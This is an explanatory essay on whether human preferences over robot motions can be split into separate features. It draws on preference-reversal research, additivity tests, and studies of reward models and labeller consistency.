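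In the transcript of Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview with one student, the student chose the safer of two bets all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550 points. At his final prices, someone could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer one he preferred, buy that back for 400, and start again with a gain of 150 points.

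This student made the same choice every time he saw a pair of bets again, and his prices always ranked the bets in the same order. But his choices and his prices ranked them in opposite orders. Researchers often check the people who label robot clips by their repeat consistency, the share of repeated comparisons they answer the same way. High repeat consistency shows that a person answers one kind of question reliably, but it doesn't show whether they would express the same preference when asked another kind.

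Economists saw the finding as a threat. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic writes that David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They addressed thirteen possible objections, including the worry that people behave oddly in front of psychologists, and still found many reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found many reversals in a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets, 87 percent of the players who chose the P bet put a higher price on the $ bet.

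### Slovic's account of constructed preference

Slovic thinks people construct many of their preferences when they have to answer, rather than looking them up on a "master list". They may start from a convenient number and adjust it, go by the most important feature, ignore differences that seem minor, or think of new considerations that favour one side. In the same literature, Simon (2008) adds that people change their preferences while making a decision.

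Slovic applies this view to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and medical treatments. His account allows for firm preferences elsewhere. For example, most people already know that they don't want a robot to hit them. But few have considered whether a robot arm should take two seconds longer to pass 10 centimetres farther from a laptop, so his account should apply to trade-offs of this kind.

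The reversals could also have come from circular preferences, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Slovic, Tversky and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by adding a fixed sum of money that people could choose instead of either bet. Only 10 percent of the reversals were circular. In the other 90 percent, the price people named for a bet did not match the amount they would actually accept for it. Nearly two-thirds of all reversals came from overpricing the bet with the larger prize.

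This result somewhat weakens the case for constructed preferences, because people may have a clear preference and be bad at turning it into dollars. In another experiment Slovic describes, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, which are harder to use as a starting point for a price. Still, 24 percent is a lot, and knowing that people overprice doesn't settle which of a person's answers a robot should believe.

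### How the task changes the weights

Tversky, Samuel Sattath and Slovic found a similar disagreement in questions that involve no gambling. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988) distinguishes choosing from matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. One of their problems, as Slovic reports it, compared two road safety programmes. Programme X saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When people chose directly, 67 percent took X.

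Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the number that would make X and Y equally good. Someone who said that X would be as good as Y at a cost of $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million, as it did in the original table. By this reasoning, only 4 percent of these answers favoured X.

The explanation they give is that the more important attribute, here the number of lives, gets more weight in a choice than in matching. A simple way to write this is to let the weights depend on the task:

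value = w₁(task) × score on attribute 1 + w₂(task) × score on attribute 2

Suppose a person scores the robot's path A at 4 for distance from the laptop and 1 for quickness, and path B at 2 and 4. If they give distance a weight of 0.7 and quickness 0.3 when they choose, A wins by 3.1 to 2.6. If they give both a weight of 0.5 when they match, B wins by 3.0 to 2.5. The person likes distance and quickness in both tasks, and only the relative weights have changed.

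The same pattern appears when people choose between options they have themselves made equal. In one of Slovic's early experiments, people filled in the cash part of a gift package so that it was worth as much to them as another package with a different mix of cash and coupons. When they had to choose between the two a week later, 88 percent took the package that was better on whichever part they considered more important, although an even split might have been expected. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (2022) found the same pattern in a preregistered study of 1,348 people choosing medical treatments. After calling two treatments equally good, members of the Swedish public took the one with the lower health risk in 92 percent of choices, and experts did so in 84 percent.

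Some robot studies collect ratings instead of choices, but this does not avoid the problem. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that rating scales gave results between those of choice and matching. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* attributes the difference to people's goals. A choice requires them to tell the options apart, so they rely on the most important attribute, while matching requires them to make the options equal.

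Changing weights may not fully explain why people's answers differ between tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) ran three experiments on ratings and buying prices for gambles, and the results did not fit contingent weighting. They propose that people combine the same information by a different rule in each task. If so, a learner that allowed only the weights to vary would still misread some answers.

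How much contingent weighting matters for a robot depends on what its program learns from each answer. Peng and colleagues ask which of two options is better on each feature, and contingent weighting gives no reason to expect those answers to reverse. But the trade-offs between features change with how people are asked, so a program that learns them from choices may be wrong about how much extra time the same person would say they'd accept for a given gain in distance.

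### Reasons that come to mind

Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993), in *Reason-based choice*, explain many such effects by saying that people facing a hard choice look for reasons to justify it to themselves and others. They count anything that affects the decision as a reason, whether or not the person could put it into words. Different questions bring different reasons to mind, so they can lead to different choices.

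One experiment asked students to imagine a one-day sale. When the shop offered a Sony CD player for $99, 66 percent would buy it and 34 percent would wait. When it also offered a better Aiwa player for $169, 27 percent would buy each player and 46 percent would wait. If each option had a fixed value, adding the Aiwa could not make waiting more popular. Shafir and colleagues argue that the Sony alone is an obvious bargain, but adding the second player removes the easy reason for buying it. The students might instead have taken the second offer as a sign that better deals were around. But a similar effect occurred with real prizes and no option to wait. Seventy-five percent of people gave up $1.50 for a metal pen, but only 47 percent did so when they could choose between that pen and a pair of plastic ones.

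Adding an option can also give people a reason to choose one of the others. When people were offered a $110 Emerson microwave oven and a $180 Panasonic, 43 percent chose the Panasonic. When the choices also included a $200 Panasonic with a smaller discount, 60 percent chose the $180 one, which now looked like a good deal. Effects like this grow when people expect to justify their decisions to others. This matters for robots because asking labellers to explain every choice creates that expectation.

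The best-known example in the paper is less secure. People read about two parents in a custody dispute, one average in every way and one with striking strengths and weaknesses. Sixty-four percent would award custody to the second parent, but 55 percent of another group would deny it to the same parent. Shafir and colleagues conclude that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject. Other researchers later repeated the eight problems from this line of work with a larger sample and found no consistent effect. A robot designer therefore has little reason to expect systematically different answers from asking "Which is worse?" instead of "Which is better?".

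Reason-based choice gives some support to the view that preferences have parts. A low price makes people more willing to buy a CD player, so it is a causal reason. But the experiments are evidence against the assumption that the same reasons will apply, with the same force, in the next comparison.

### When analysing reasons changes the judgement

If reasons shape decisions, asking for them might change what people prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with five brands of strawberry jam that trained tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45 for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Forty-nine students tasted and rated the jams, and some first analysed why they felt as they did about each one.

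Compared with the other students, those who analysed their reasons agreed much less with the experts. Culture Making's *thinking too much about strawberry jam*, a popular account of the study, reports a correlation of only 0.11 between their ratings and the experts', which is close to no relationship.

A second study, of 243 students choosing college courses, is closer to what robot researchers do. Some students analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course, much as people do when a program asks them about each feature in turn. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than a control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, which people then use to decide, while evaluating every attribute makes the options seem more alike. The second group's result is some of the closest evidence that judging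 the parts can be worse than judging the whole, though it does not show that the students' original preferences had no parts.

Agreement with experts is also an odd standard for a preference. A student who enjoys the 44th-ranked jam has not made a mistake, and that student's robot should buy it. The jam study shows that analysing reasons changed the students' ratings, but not whether the new ratings were less truly their own. In *Introspecting about reasons can reduce post-choice satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better standard, people's later satisfaction, and report that analysing reasons can reduce it. They accept that a preference formed by thinking about reasons could be better informed. The general size of the effect remains uncertain because the jam study was small and the follow-up came from the same research group.

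For robot learning, this means that asking people for reasons may change what they choose. Wilson and Schooler's students analysed their reasons before they rated the jams, whereas a program that asks "Why?" after each choice can affect only later choices. Someone who has said "it stayed clear of the laptop" five times may start looking for distance and stop noticing speed. Their choices would then appear increasingly consistent, and their stated reasons increasingly accurate, because the questions had simplified their preference.

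This could also explain why choices were more consistent in Basu and colleagues' pilot, where the feature questions may have given people a simpler rule to follow. But the main driving study provides some evidence that the questions didn't change choices for the worse, since the students mostly preferred the car trained with those questions. If the questions had led them to teach the car something they did not want, they should have liked the result less, unless they were still judging by the features they had just named.

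### Practice, and stable rules for forming a preference

Even after his experiments with Grether, Plott proposed that people have coherent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. This is the discovered preference hypothesis. If he is right, people's early answers are poor evidence of what they want, and answers given after experience are much better evidence. Slovic reports two studies that fit this idea, in which preference reversals disappeared in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

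These conditions were strict, and reversals persisted in other experiments where people traded bets in a market, and among the men who made every decision three times for real money. When people lose money each time they contradict themselves, they may also learn to be consistent without learning more about what they want. The experts in the study of medical treatments already had experience of such decisions but still showed most of the effect.

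People who label robot clips usually get repetition without feedback. They may judge hundreds of pairs without ever living with a robot trained on their answers, so they have little chance to discover that the "careful" motion becomes annoyingly slow with repeated use. If Plott's hypothesis is right, someone who has used the robot for a month should give more stable answers across different kinds of question than someone who has only watched clips.

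Another reply is that preferences can be predictable even if people form them on the spot. In the gambling experiments, the prices people gave consistently followed the size of the prize, and their choices followed the possible loss. A reward model trained on choices could learn how people choose and predict new choices accurately. This is a good defence of pairwise comparisons when a robot only needs to predict more answers of the same kind. It is weaker when a program combines choices with ratings, corrections and stated reasons as if they all measured the same quantity.

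### Parts whose weights change

On an intermediate view, preferences have parts, but how much each part counts depends on the situation. Dietrich and List (2013) formalise this view in *Reason-Based Rationalization*. They describe a person by the properties that person cares about in each context and by a ranking of bundles of those properties. The person prefers option x to option y in a given context if x's bundle of relevant properties ranks higher than y's.

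Context can affect preferences in two ways. A person may care about different properties in different contexts, such as distance from the laptop only when the cup is open. They may also care about a property of the context itself, or of how an option relates to it, such as whether a motion is the more cautious of the two available. The account ranks whole bundles of properties, and the ranking need not be a sum of separate values for each property, so it also allows a pause to be good near a hand and bad over an empty table.

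If the relevant properties can change with every comparison, the theory will fit any set of choices and can't predict the next one. Dietrich and List address this by working out which patterns of choice their account implies. For a robot to use the account in practice, the same weights must hold over many comparisons, and the robot must be able to detect whatever changes them, such as a missing lid.

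### What each view predicts for robot motions

Researchers could ask a person to compare two ways a robot might carry coffee past a laptop, one slower and farther from the laptop, the other faster and closer. They could also ask about speed and distance separately, ask for reasons before the choice, or ask how fast the closer path would have to be for the two to be equally good.

| | Separate speed and distance answers | Reasons given before the choice | Choice compared with matching |
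|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences built from separate reasons | Add up to the overall choice, with the same weights each time | Leave the choice unchanged | Same path favoured, apart from random error |
| Preferences for a whole | Predict the choice poorly, however many features the list has | May make the choice less decisive | Same path favoured, if the person can answer the matching question at all |
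| Preferences formed while choosing | Predict the choice best if the person answers them first | Move the choice towards the reasons given | Favoured path can reverse |
| Parts whose weights change | Add up to the choice once the robot knows the situation | Change the choice if they draw attention to a part | Favoured path can reverse, usually towards the more important feature in the choice |

A failed prediction would not always show which view is right. If separate answers about speed and distance do not predict the overall choice, the person may be judging the motion as a whole, or the researchers may have left out something that matters, such as motor noise. Reversals between choice and matching would count more clearly against fixed weights, but they would fit both the view that weights depend on the situation and the view that people form them anew each time they choose. To distinguish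 these two views, researchers could test whether weights learned in some scenes predict choices in others of the same kind, for example with a new table and another open cup. The predictions should hold if weights depend on the situation, but fail if people form them anew each time, even though nothing that mattered to the person has changed.

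## What separability requires and how it can be tested

In the 1960s, economists and psychologists worked out the conditions under which a preference can be split into separate features, and researchers can check most of these conditions with ordinary pairwise comparisons.

### Preferential independence and sums

Preferential independence is the formal name for separability. A set of features Y is preferentially independent of the remaining features Z if a person who prefers y₁ to y₂ at one fixed setting of Z also prefers y₁ to y₂ at every other setting. *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (Raiffa and Keeney, 1975) sets out this condition for people who help others make complicated decisions.

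Separability can hold in one direction only. Suppose someone always wants a robot arm to move slowly. When it is slow, they like it to pass close by so that they can take a cup from it, but when it is fast, they want it far away. Their ranking of distances depends on speed, even though they prefer slow movement at every distance.

A program that adds up one score per feature, as in Peng and colleagues' mushroom equation, needs the preference to be additive:

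V(trajectory) = v₁(speed) + v₂(distance) + v₃(noise)

Every additive preference is separable. If two trajectories have the same distance and noise, their scores for those features cancel and only speed decides between them. But a preference can be separable in each feature and still not be additive. Suppose a person likes slower, farther and quieter motions, whatever the other features are. They choose a fast, distant path over a slow, near one when the motor is quiet, but the slow, near path when it is loud. Each feature is separable, but the trade-off between speed and distance depends on noise. A sum of scores can't reproduce this, because the noise score would cancel and the person would choose the same path both times.

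Mutual preferential independence rules out such cases by requiring the condition to hold for every group of features. If at least three features matter, mutual independence and some technical conditions, such as continuity, guarantee that the preferences can be represented as a sum of separate scores, one for each feature. Ten features form 1,022 groups, but checking nine overlapping pairs is enough.

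### Double cancellation

With only two features, there is no third one to hold fixed, so researchers need a different test. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013), which first appeared in 1960, uses a theorem about three families of parallel lines. On a chart with speed along the bottom and distance up the side, vertical lines join motions of equal speed, horizontal lines join motions of equal distance, and curves join motions that the person likes equally. If the preference is additive, one can stretch and squeeze the two scales until the curves become parallel straight lines, because all points with the same sum lie on one diagonal.

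Duncan Luce and John Tukey reached a similar result in 1964 from the order of preferences alone. As *Fundamental Measurement* recounts, the physicist Norman Campbell had argued that measurement requires a physical way of adding, such as putting two weights on the same scale. Nobody can physically add a liking for slowness to a liking for distance. Luce and Tukey showed that a suitable ordering of combinations can take the place of physical addition.

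One of their conditions is double cancellation. Suppose a person prefers a fast motion at middle distance to a medium-speed motion nearby, and a medium-speed motion far away to a slow one at middle distance. If their preference is a sum of a speed score f and a distance score g, then:

f(fast) + g(middle) > f(medium) + g(near)

f(medium) + g(far) > f(slow) + g(middle)

Adding the two lines and crossing out f(medium) and g(middle), which appear on both sides, leaves f(fast) + g(far) > f(slow) + g(near). So the person must also prefer the fast, far motion to the slow, near one.

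The person in the next table does not. The numbers rank nine motions from worst (1) to best (9).

| | Near | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Slow | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The person prefers slower motion at every distance and more distance at every speed, so the preference is separable. They also make both of the choices above (3 beats 2, and 8 beats 7). But they rank the fast, far motion below the slow, near one, so no sum of speed and distance scores fits their preferences.

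A single violation would not prove much, because people make mistakes. Someone whose preference is additive but who answers 10 percent of comparisons wrongly will get the first two right and the third wrong about 8 percent of the time. Researchers would need to repeat the comparisons and check whether violations are more common than mistakes alone would produce. Passing the test would not prove additivity either, because in a small set of clips all the double cancellations may hold while a longer chain of comparisons fails to cancel.

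### Speed, fullness and spill risk

When a preference reverses outright, simpler evidence is enough. Suppose a person gives these scores to a robot carrying a cup:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cup | 4 | 2 |
| Full cup | 1 | 3 |

A sum would have to give "fast" a higher score than "slow" for the empty cup and a lower score for the full cup. No sum of separate scores for speed and fullness can do both.

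We can add a third feature, spill risk, which is present only when the cup is full and the arm is fast. Every motion starts at 2 points, gains 2 if the arm is fast and 1 if the cup is full, and loses 4 if there is spill risk.

| | Base | Speed | Full cup | Spill risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, empty | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Slow, empty | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fast, full | 2 | +2 | +1 | −4 | 1 |
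| Slow, full | 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 3 |

A sum fits again, although the person's preferences haven't changed. Whether a preference is separable therefore depends on which features the robot uses to describe it.

Adding a feature can make a failed sum fit, but four adjustable numbers can fit any four totals, so the good fit above is no evidence that the person cares about spills. Spill risk is more useful than a feature like "is a football" only if the robot can measure it separately and use it to predict something new. A good test would be to put a lid on the full cup. The sum then gives 5 for fast and 3 for slow, so the person should prefer the fast motion again. If they still want the slow one, they may have been worried about something else, such as a heavy cup hitting them.

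Both clips in a comparison usually show the same cup, so the point for a full cup cancels, and no number of such comparisons can reveal it. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* makes this argument about language models, where people compare two responses to the same prompt. If the prompt's effect were additive, a reward model could ignore the prompt, but the paper argues that it rarely is. For example, people may want a summary to have a conciseness of 8 out of 10 and a story to have 4. A response at 7 would then beat a response at 5 as a summary but lose to it as a story. As with spills, adding a feature for closeness to the task's ideal would remove the reversal.

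### Interactions that depend on the scale

Features can also interact without causing a reversal. In this example, a slow motion is always better than a fast one, but slowness adds only 1 point near the laptop and 4 points far from it:

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 1 | 2 |
| Far | 4 | 8 |

Taking base-2 logarithms turns the scores into 0 and 1 for the near motions, and 2 and 3 for the far ones. Slowness now adds 1 point at both distances. The order of the four motions does not change, so if we have only a ranking, the interaction came only from how we wrote the scores. *A Parametric Representation of Additive Value Functions* gives conditions for a preference to be additive and discusses how to turn a nonadditive formula into an additive one.

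No such change of scale can remove the reversal in the cup example, because any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves fast above slow for the empty cup and below it for the full one. Such a transformation also leaves equal scores equal. So if someone doesn't care how close a spoon comes but wants a knife kept away, no rescaling will turn their scores into a sum of one term for the utensil and one for the distance.

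The Bradley-Terry model removes much of the freedom to rescale scores, because score differences determine its choice probabilities. With the original scores, the model predicts that a person will choose the slow motion 73 percent of the time near the laptop and 98 percent of the time far from it. With the logarithms, it predicts 73 percent in both places, even though the two versions rank everything identically. Under Bradley-Terry, a score that adds a speed term and a distance term fits only if the log-odds of choosing slow over fast, ln(p / (1 − p)), are the same at every distance.

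This test is stricter than any that a ranking allows, but it needs a lot of data. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 30 answers at each distance to distinguish 73 percent from 98 percent, and nearly 600 to distinguish 73 percent from 80 percent. Few people will judge the same two clips hundreds of times. Researchers could pool answers from many people, but then a difference between people might look like an interaction between features.

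The test also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. The model predicts that someone who chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, and B over C equally often, will choose A over C 88 percent of the time. If that prediction fails, unequal log-odds may not mean that the features interact. Even if it holds, the log-odds may be unequal just because the person finds speed easier to see when the laptop is far away. Reversals are harder to explain this way, because paying less attention should push choices towards chance, not make people reliably prefer the opposite motion.

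Researchers who ask about each feature separately may also be assuming that strength of preference can be measured. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) contains an exchange on this between two decision analysts, Dyer and Smith. Smith asked whether mutual preferential independence was enough to justify adding up attribute scores. Dyer agreed that it was, but replied that anyone who scores each attribute without explicit trade-offs against another is making this further assumption. If a program learns only that someone prefers robot A's speed and robot B's distance, it cannot tell which difference matters more to them. It must get this from their overall choices or from how strongly they feel about each difference.

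### Components that are nobody's reasons

Even when a sum of terms predicts a person's choices well, the terms may not be that person's reasons. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits preferences into parts without asking anyone what the parts are. The resulting Decomposed Reward Models came from about 550,000 comparisons between pairs of written responses, some labelled by people and some by GPT models.

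A language model first turns each response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The program then subtracts the rejected response's embedding from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction becomes a small reward model that scores responses by how far they lie along it. One of the language models produces 2,048 directions and another 4,096. To adapt to a new user, the program takes a few of that user's choices and gives more weight to the directions that agree with them.

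In a test with five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, the combined directions raised the smaller language model's average accuracy from 71 to 90 percent, using only five example choices for each quality. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, reached 85 percent, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from. With a larger model, the better of two kinds of random directions achieved only about a third of the gain, so the principal components seem to capture something useful.

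There is a mathematical reason not to treat them as reasons. In Luo and colleagues' derivation, the differences average zero and the components come from the matrix

Σ = average of z zᵀ

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a pair changes z to −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ equals z zᵀ, so the matrix stays the same. The program would therefore have found the same components if everyone had made the opposite choices. The components describe how the responses in each pair differ, and Luo and colleagues note that the components' signs are arbitrary. The choices matter only later, when the program sets each component's sign and weight.

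Suppose a robot's dataset contains only pairs in which the slower motion is also farther from the laptop. If the two differences are equally large, the first principal component will mix slowness and distance, and it will be the same whether a person cares only about the laptop or only about speed. Principal components also have to be at right angles to each other, but people's reasons can overlap, as "careful" and "smooth" do.

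Luo and colleagues call their directions interpretable because some scored especially well on particular qualities. But for the smaller model, one direction scored best on both user-friendliness and humour, and another on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The researchers did not examine each direction by hand to see what it represented.

### Confounding and targeted changes

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* uses a framework from medical trials to study what causes choices. The pair of options corresponds to the treatment, and the choice to the patient's outcome. Each person has a potential choice for every pair they might see, but researchers observe only the choices for the pairs they show that person.

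The simplest obstacle is that features are correlated in the data. The paper demonstrates this with a reward for written responses that gives truthfulness a weight of one quarter and following instructions a weight of three quarters. A formula generated the choices. The researchers trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons, varying the correlation between the two scores from set to set, then tested the models on new pairs.

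| Correlation in the training pairs | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on pairs where the two scores disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

As in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, ordinary test accuracy does little to reveal the problem. A model learns how to weigh two features from pairs in which each option is better on one of them, such as a slow, near motion and a fast, far one. If the differences between options follow a bell curve on both features, the share of such pairs is ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between them. This share falls from 50 percent at no correlation to 14 percent at a correlation of 0.9. In the full dataset, truthfulness and following instructions had a correlation of 0.63, so the damaging levels in the table are realistic.

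Confounding is harder to spot because its source is outside the options. It occurs when something about the people affects both what they see and what they choose. In the paper's example, medical experts ask technical questions and also like answers full of jargon. A reward model might learn that technical questions should get jargon, and then favour jargon for a worried patient who asks one. Or suppose parents label clips from kitchens and engineers label clips from workshops. If parents want robots to be slow everywhere, a reward model may wrongly learn that being in a kitchen is the reason to be slow.

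The paper tested this with conversations from two groups of labellers, one judging how helpful a response was and the other how harmless. The two groups also saw different kinds of prompt. The reward models received the labeller's goal as an input, but when each goal always appeared with the same kind of prompt in training, all three designs scored below 55 percent on the opposite combinations, where guessing would give 50. Better training therefore could not make up for a complete lack of those combinations in the data. When a tenth of the training examples had the opposite combination, a model trained to discard information about the prompt type reached 58.9 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the standard design. With prompts assigned at random, the two models reached 63.7 and 60.0 percent respectively.

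Even this test was easier than most real ones, because the researchers knew each labeller's goal and had synthetic labels for the opposite combinations. They recommend assigning pairs to people at random where possible and generating pairs that differ in one feature at a time. They also suggest collecting people's explanations as hints about which features to vary.

The paper proposes summarising these tests with an "average marginal component effect". This is how often people choose an option with a certain feature over an otherwise identical option without it, averaged across many settings of the other features. A result of 0.5 means the feature has no effect on average. But the average can be misleading if features interact. With the cup scores above, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person chooses fast over slow 88 percent of the time for an empty cup and 12 percent of the time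 for a full one. If half the cups are full, the average is exactly 0.5, although speed strongly affects every choice. If a tenth are full, the average is 0.80. Researchers should therefore report the effect of speed separately for full and empty cups.

### When speed cannot change on its own

Changing one feature at a time is harder with robots than with text, because physics ties some features together. An arm takes 5 seconds to travel 1 metre at 20 centimetres a second, and 2 seconds at 50 centimetres a second. A person who prefers the slower clip may like the speed itself or the extra time to see what the arm is doing. No experiment can change the arm's steady speed while keeping both its path length and travel time fixed.

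Researchers can instead change what goes along with speed:

| How the fast clip is made | What differs from the slow clip besides speed |
|---|---|
| Same 1-metre path | It ends 3 seconds sooner |
| Same path, then a 3-second wait | It includes a wait |
| Path lengthened to 2.5 metres | The arm travels farther |

If someone prefers the slow clip all three times, speed is the most likely reason, because it is the only difference that all three comparisons share. But speed might not be the whole explanation, since faster motors can be louder and a cup that moves faster is more likely to spill. Researchers could check by muting the clips or putting a lid on the cup.

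Distance from an object is easier to isolate. Moving the laptop instead of the arm, as Ngui and colleagues did, changes the distance without changing the motion. It may be more accurate to treat speed and duration as a single reason unless the robot has to choose between them, for example by deciding whether to move fast and then wait.

### Features that depend on context

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, built a method for preferences that change with the situation. They argue that context often changes how much a feature matters but not the underlying preference. For example, a person who values safety still values it when the stove is off, but the robot's distance from the stove no longer affects safety. The method applies the view that preferences have parts whose weights depend on context.

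The method starts with ordinary features, such as distance from the stove, scaled from 0 to 1. For each one, the robot learns a calibrated feature, which takes the original value and the whole state of the scene and returns a new value from 0 to 1. The calibrated stove distance should be the same everywhere if the stove is off, but should fall as the arm gets closer if the stove is hot. The robot then learns a weighted sum of the calibrated features, so they play the same role as spill risk in the cup example, but nobody has to write their formulas by hand.

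To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two still scenes and asks in which one the robot better respects that feature, given the context, or whether the two are equal. For laptop distance, the person might pick an empty mug over a full one held close to the laptop. The program fits the calibrated values to these answers with the Bradley-Terry model, then asks for overall preferences to learn the weights.

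Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested their method on simulated people, with a robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. They compared it with methods that learn from overall preferences on many tasks, and first trained all of them on the same number of answers. After five further overall comparisons, the new method was 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate at predicting choices than the best alternative when context affected one feature, and 4 to 9 points more accurate when it affected all three. But the simulated people's preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, and when context affected only one feature, the researchers specified which one for the program. These results show how much data the method can save if its assumptions are right.

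Twelve people then taught the robot their own preferences about two features: how far a utensil should stay from a person, depending on the utensil's sharpness, and how far the robot's hand should stay from a stove, depending on the stove's heat. They answered 100 questions about each feature. Afterwards they inspected four unlabelled versions of each feature, rated from 4 to 28 how well each version matched what they wanted, and ranked the versions from 1 (best) to 4.

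| Answers used for training | Average rating | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Participants rated every trained version significantly higher than the original feature. They also rated versions trained on 50 answers significantly higher than those trained on 25, but going from 50 to 100 made little difference. Since participants knew what they had been trying to teach, their ratings are good evidence that the robot had learned it. But they judged coloured maps of where the arm could go, and never saw a robot act on what it had learned. They also gave no overall preferences, so the study doesn't show whether adding their calibrated features together would predict what they would choose.

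Before answering, participants described what they wanted in a sentence or two. Half gave a version of the same general rule for utensils, such as "The sharper the utensil, the further it should be from the person." Among the others, one wanted the knife very far away and the fork at half an arm's length. Another described a personal space that no utensil should enter, with a larger zone for sharper ones. A third participant said that distance mattered for knives and forks but not for spoons and spatulas. No sum of a utensil term and a distance term can represent that preference on any scale.

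For the stove, seven people wanted the robot's hand to stay farther away as the heat increased. One wanted it to keep at least half the width of the countertop away whenever the stove was on. These statements show that people can state the conditions their preferences depend on, but not how often they would do so unprompted, because participants had been asked how they would like heat to affect distance. Even with that prompt, one participant described a fixed circle around the stove and said that the context did not really matter.

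Another person wanted the hand to stay farther from a hotter stove "except when there's a spatula in hand". A calibrated feature can learn this exception because it takes in the whole scene. But that flexibility also makes the sum less informative. If answers about stove distance can depend on anything in view, a person could base them on their overall opinion of the scene, and a single calibrated feature could account for the entire preference. Researchers could test for this by moving the laptop while asking only about the stove. If people's answers change, they are not judging stove distance on its own. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues could not check this because they had hidden the laptop to keep the scenes uncluttered.

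## What people do when they compare robot motions and name their reasons

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers either gave people a preference to express or had a program generate the answers. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) let people judge robot motions by their own standards and then asked how they had decided. The clips showed a simulated robot arm picking up one of six cans from a table and putting it in a bin. Twelve people aged 19 to 28, most of whom knew little about robotics, compared 36 pairs of clips in about 15 minutes. They then watched a recording of their own screen, described what they had been thinking, and answered questions about their criteria.

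### General priorities and particular choices

All 12 participants named either safety or efficiency as their top priority. Safety included collisions and distances, and efficiency included speed, path length and time. They gave less recognition to what Lyu and colleagues call task quality, which includes smoothness, the tilt of the can and the robot's grip on it. But when they reviewed their choices, 11 mentioned some aspect of task quality. Six mentioned smoothness, and five mentioned the can's orientation.

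These answers can be compatible, because most participants ranked their criteria and worked down the list. If neither robot hits anything and both finish in six seconds, safety and efficiency don't distinguish them, so smoothness may be the reason for the choice even though the person cares most about safety. In a later part of the study, one participant said he considered power usage only when collisions and smoothness did not separate the clips. A robot that asks "What matters most to you?" will therefore learn something different from one that asks "Why did you pick this clip?".

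In the interviews, people also worked out their criteria as they went along. One participant first thought the robot must not knock a can over, because it probably couldn't pick the can up again. After he saw the robot push a can over and still grab it, he gave collisions a lower priority. He may have wanted the can to reach the bin all along, and changed only his belief about what the robot could do. A reward model trained on all his answers would still get conflicting evidence about collisions.

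Four participants had trouble deciding how much a feature mattered because they didn't know how much it varied. For example, many could not tell whether a path was long without knowing the range of path lengths. Path length can hardly affect any choice if all the paths are nearly the same length, but it may decide many choices if some paths are twice as long as others. So when people say at the start of a session how important efficiency is, they are partly guessing what the robot will do.

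### How often people repeat their own answers

For the main study, Lyu and colleagues recruited 42 other people and split them into two groups of 21. Everyone judged 105 different pairs of clips and saw 10 of those pairs again, with the repeats spread through the session. One group used an ordinary interface with two videos side by side. The other used FARPLS, which marks events such as collisions in the videos and charts the feature on which each clip is most unusual.

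| | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Average time for all the pairs | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Confidence in their answers (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
| Ease of forming criteria (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Feeling that they may have missed details (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |

The differences in consistency, time and ease of forming criteria were statistically significant, but those in confidence and missed details were not. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people using the ordinary interface may have been overconfident, since they were less consistent but about as confident. This is plausible, but with only 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in confidence of about half a point.

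The consistency figure limits how well anything could predict these people's answers. Suppose a person has a stable preference about each pair, and each answer independently matches it with probability p. Two answers to the same pair agree if both match the preference or both miss it:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting agreement to 0.79 gives p = (1 + √0.58) / 2, or about 0.88. For FARPLS, p is 0.94. So even a reward model that perfectly represented someone's stable preferences would mispredict about 12 percent of the answers they gave with the ordinary interface. The same limit applies to any attempt to explain those answers by the person's reasons.

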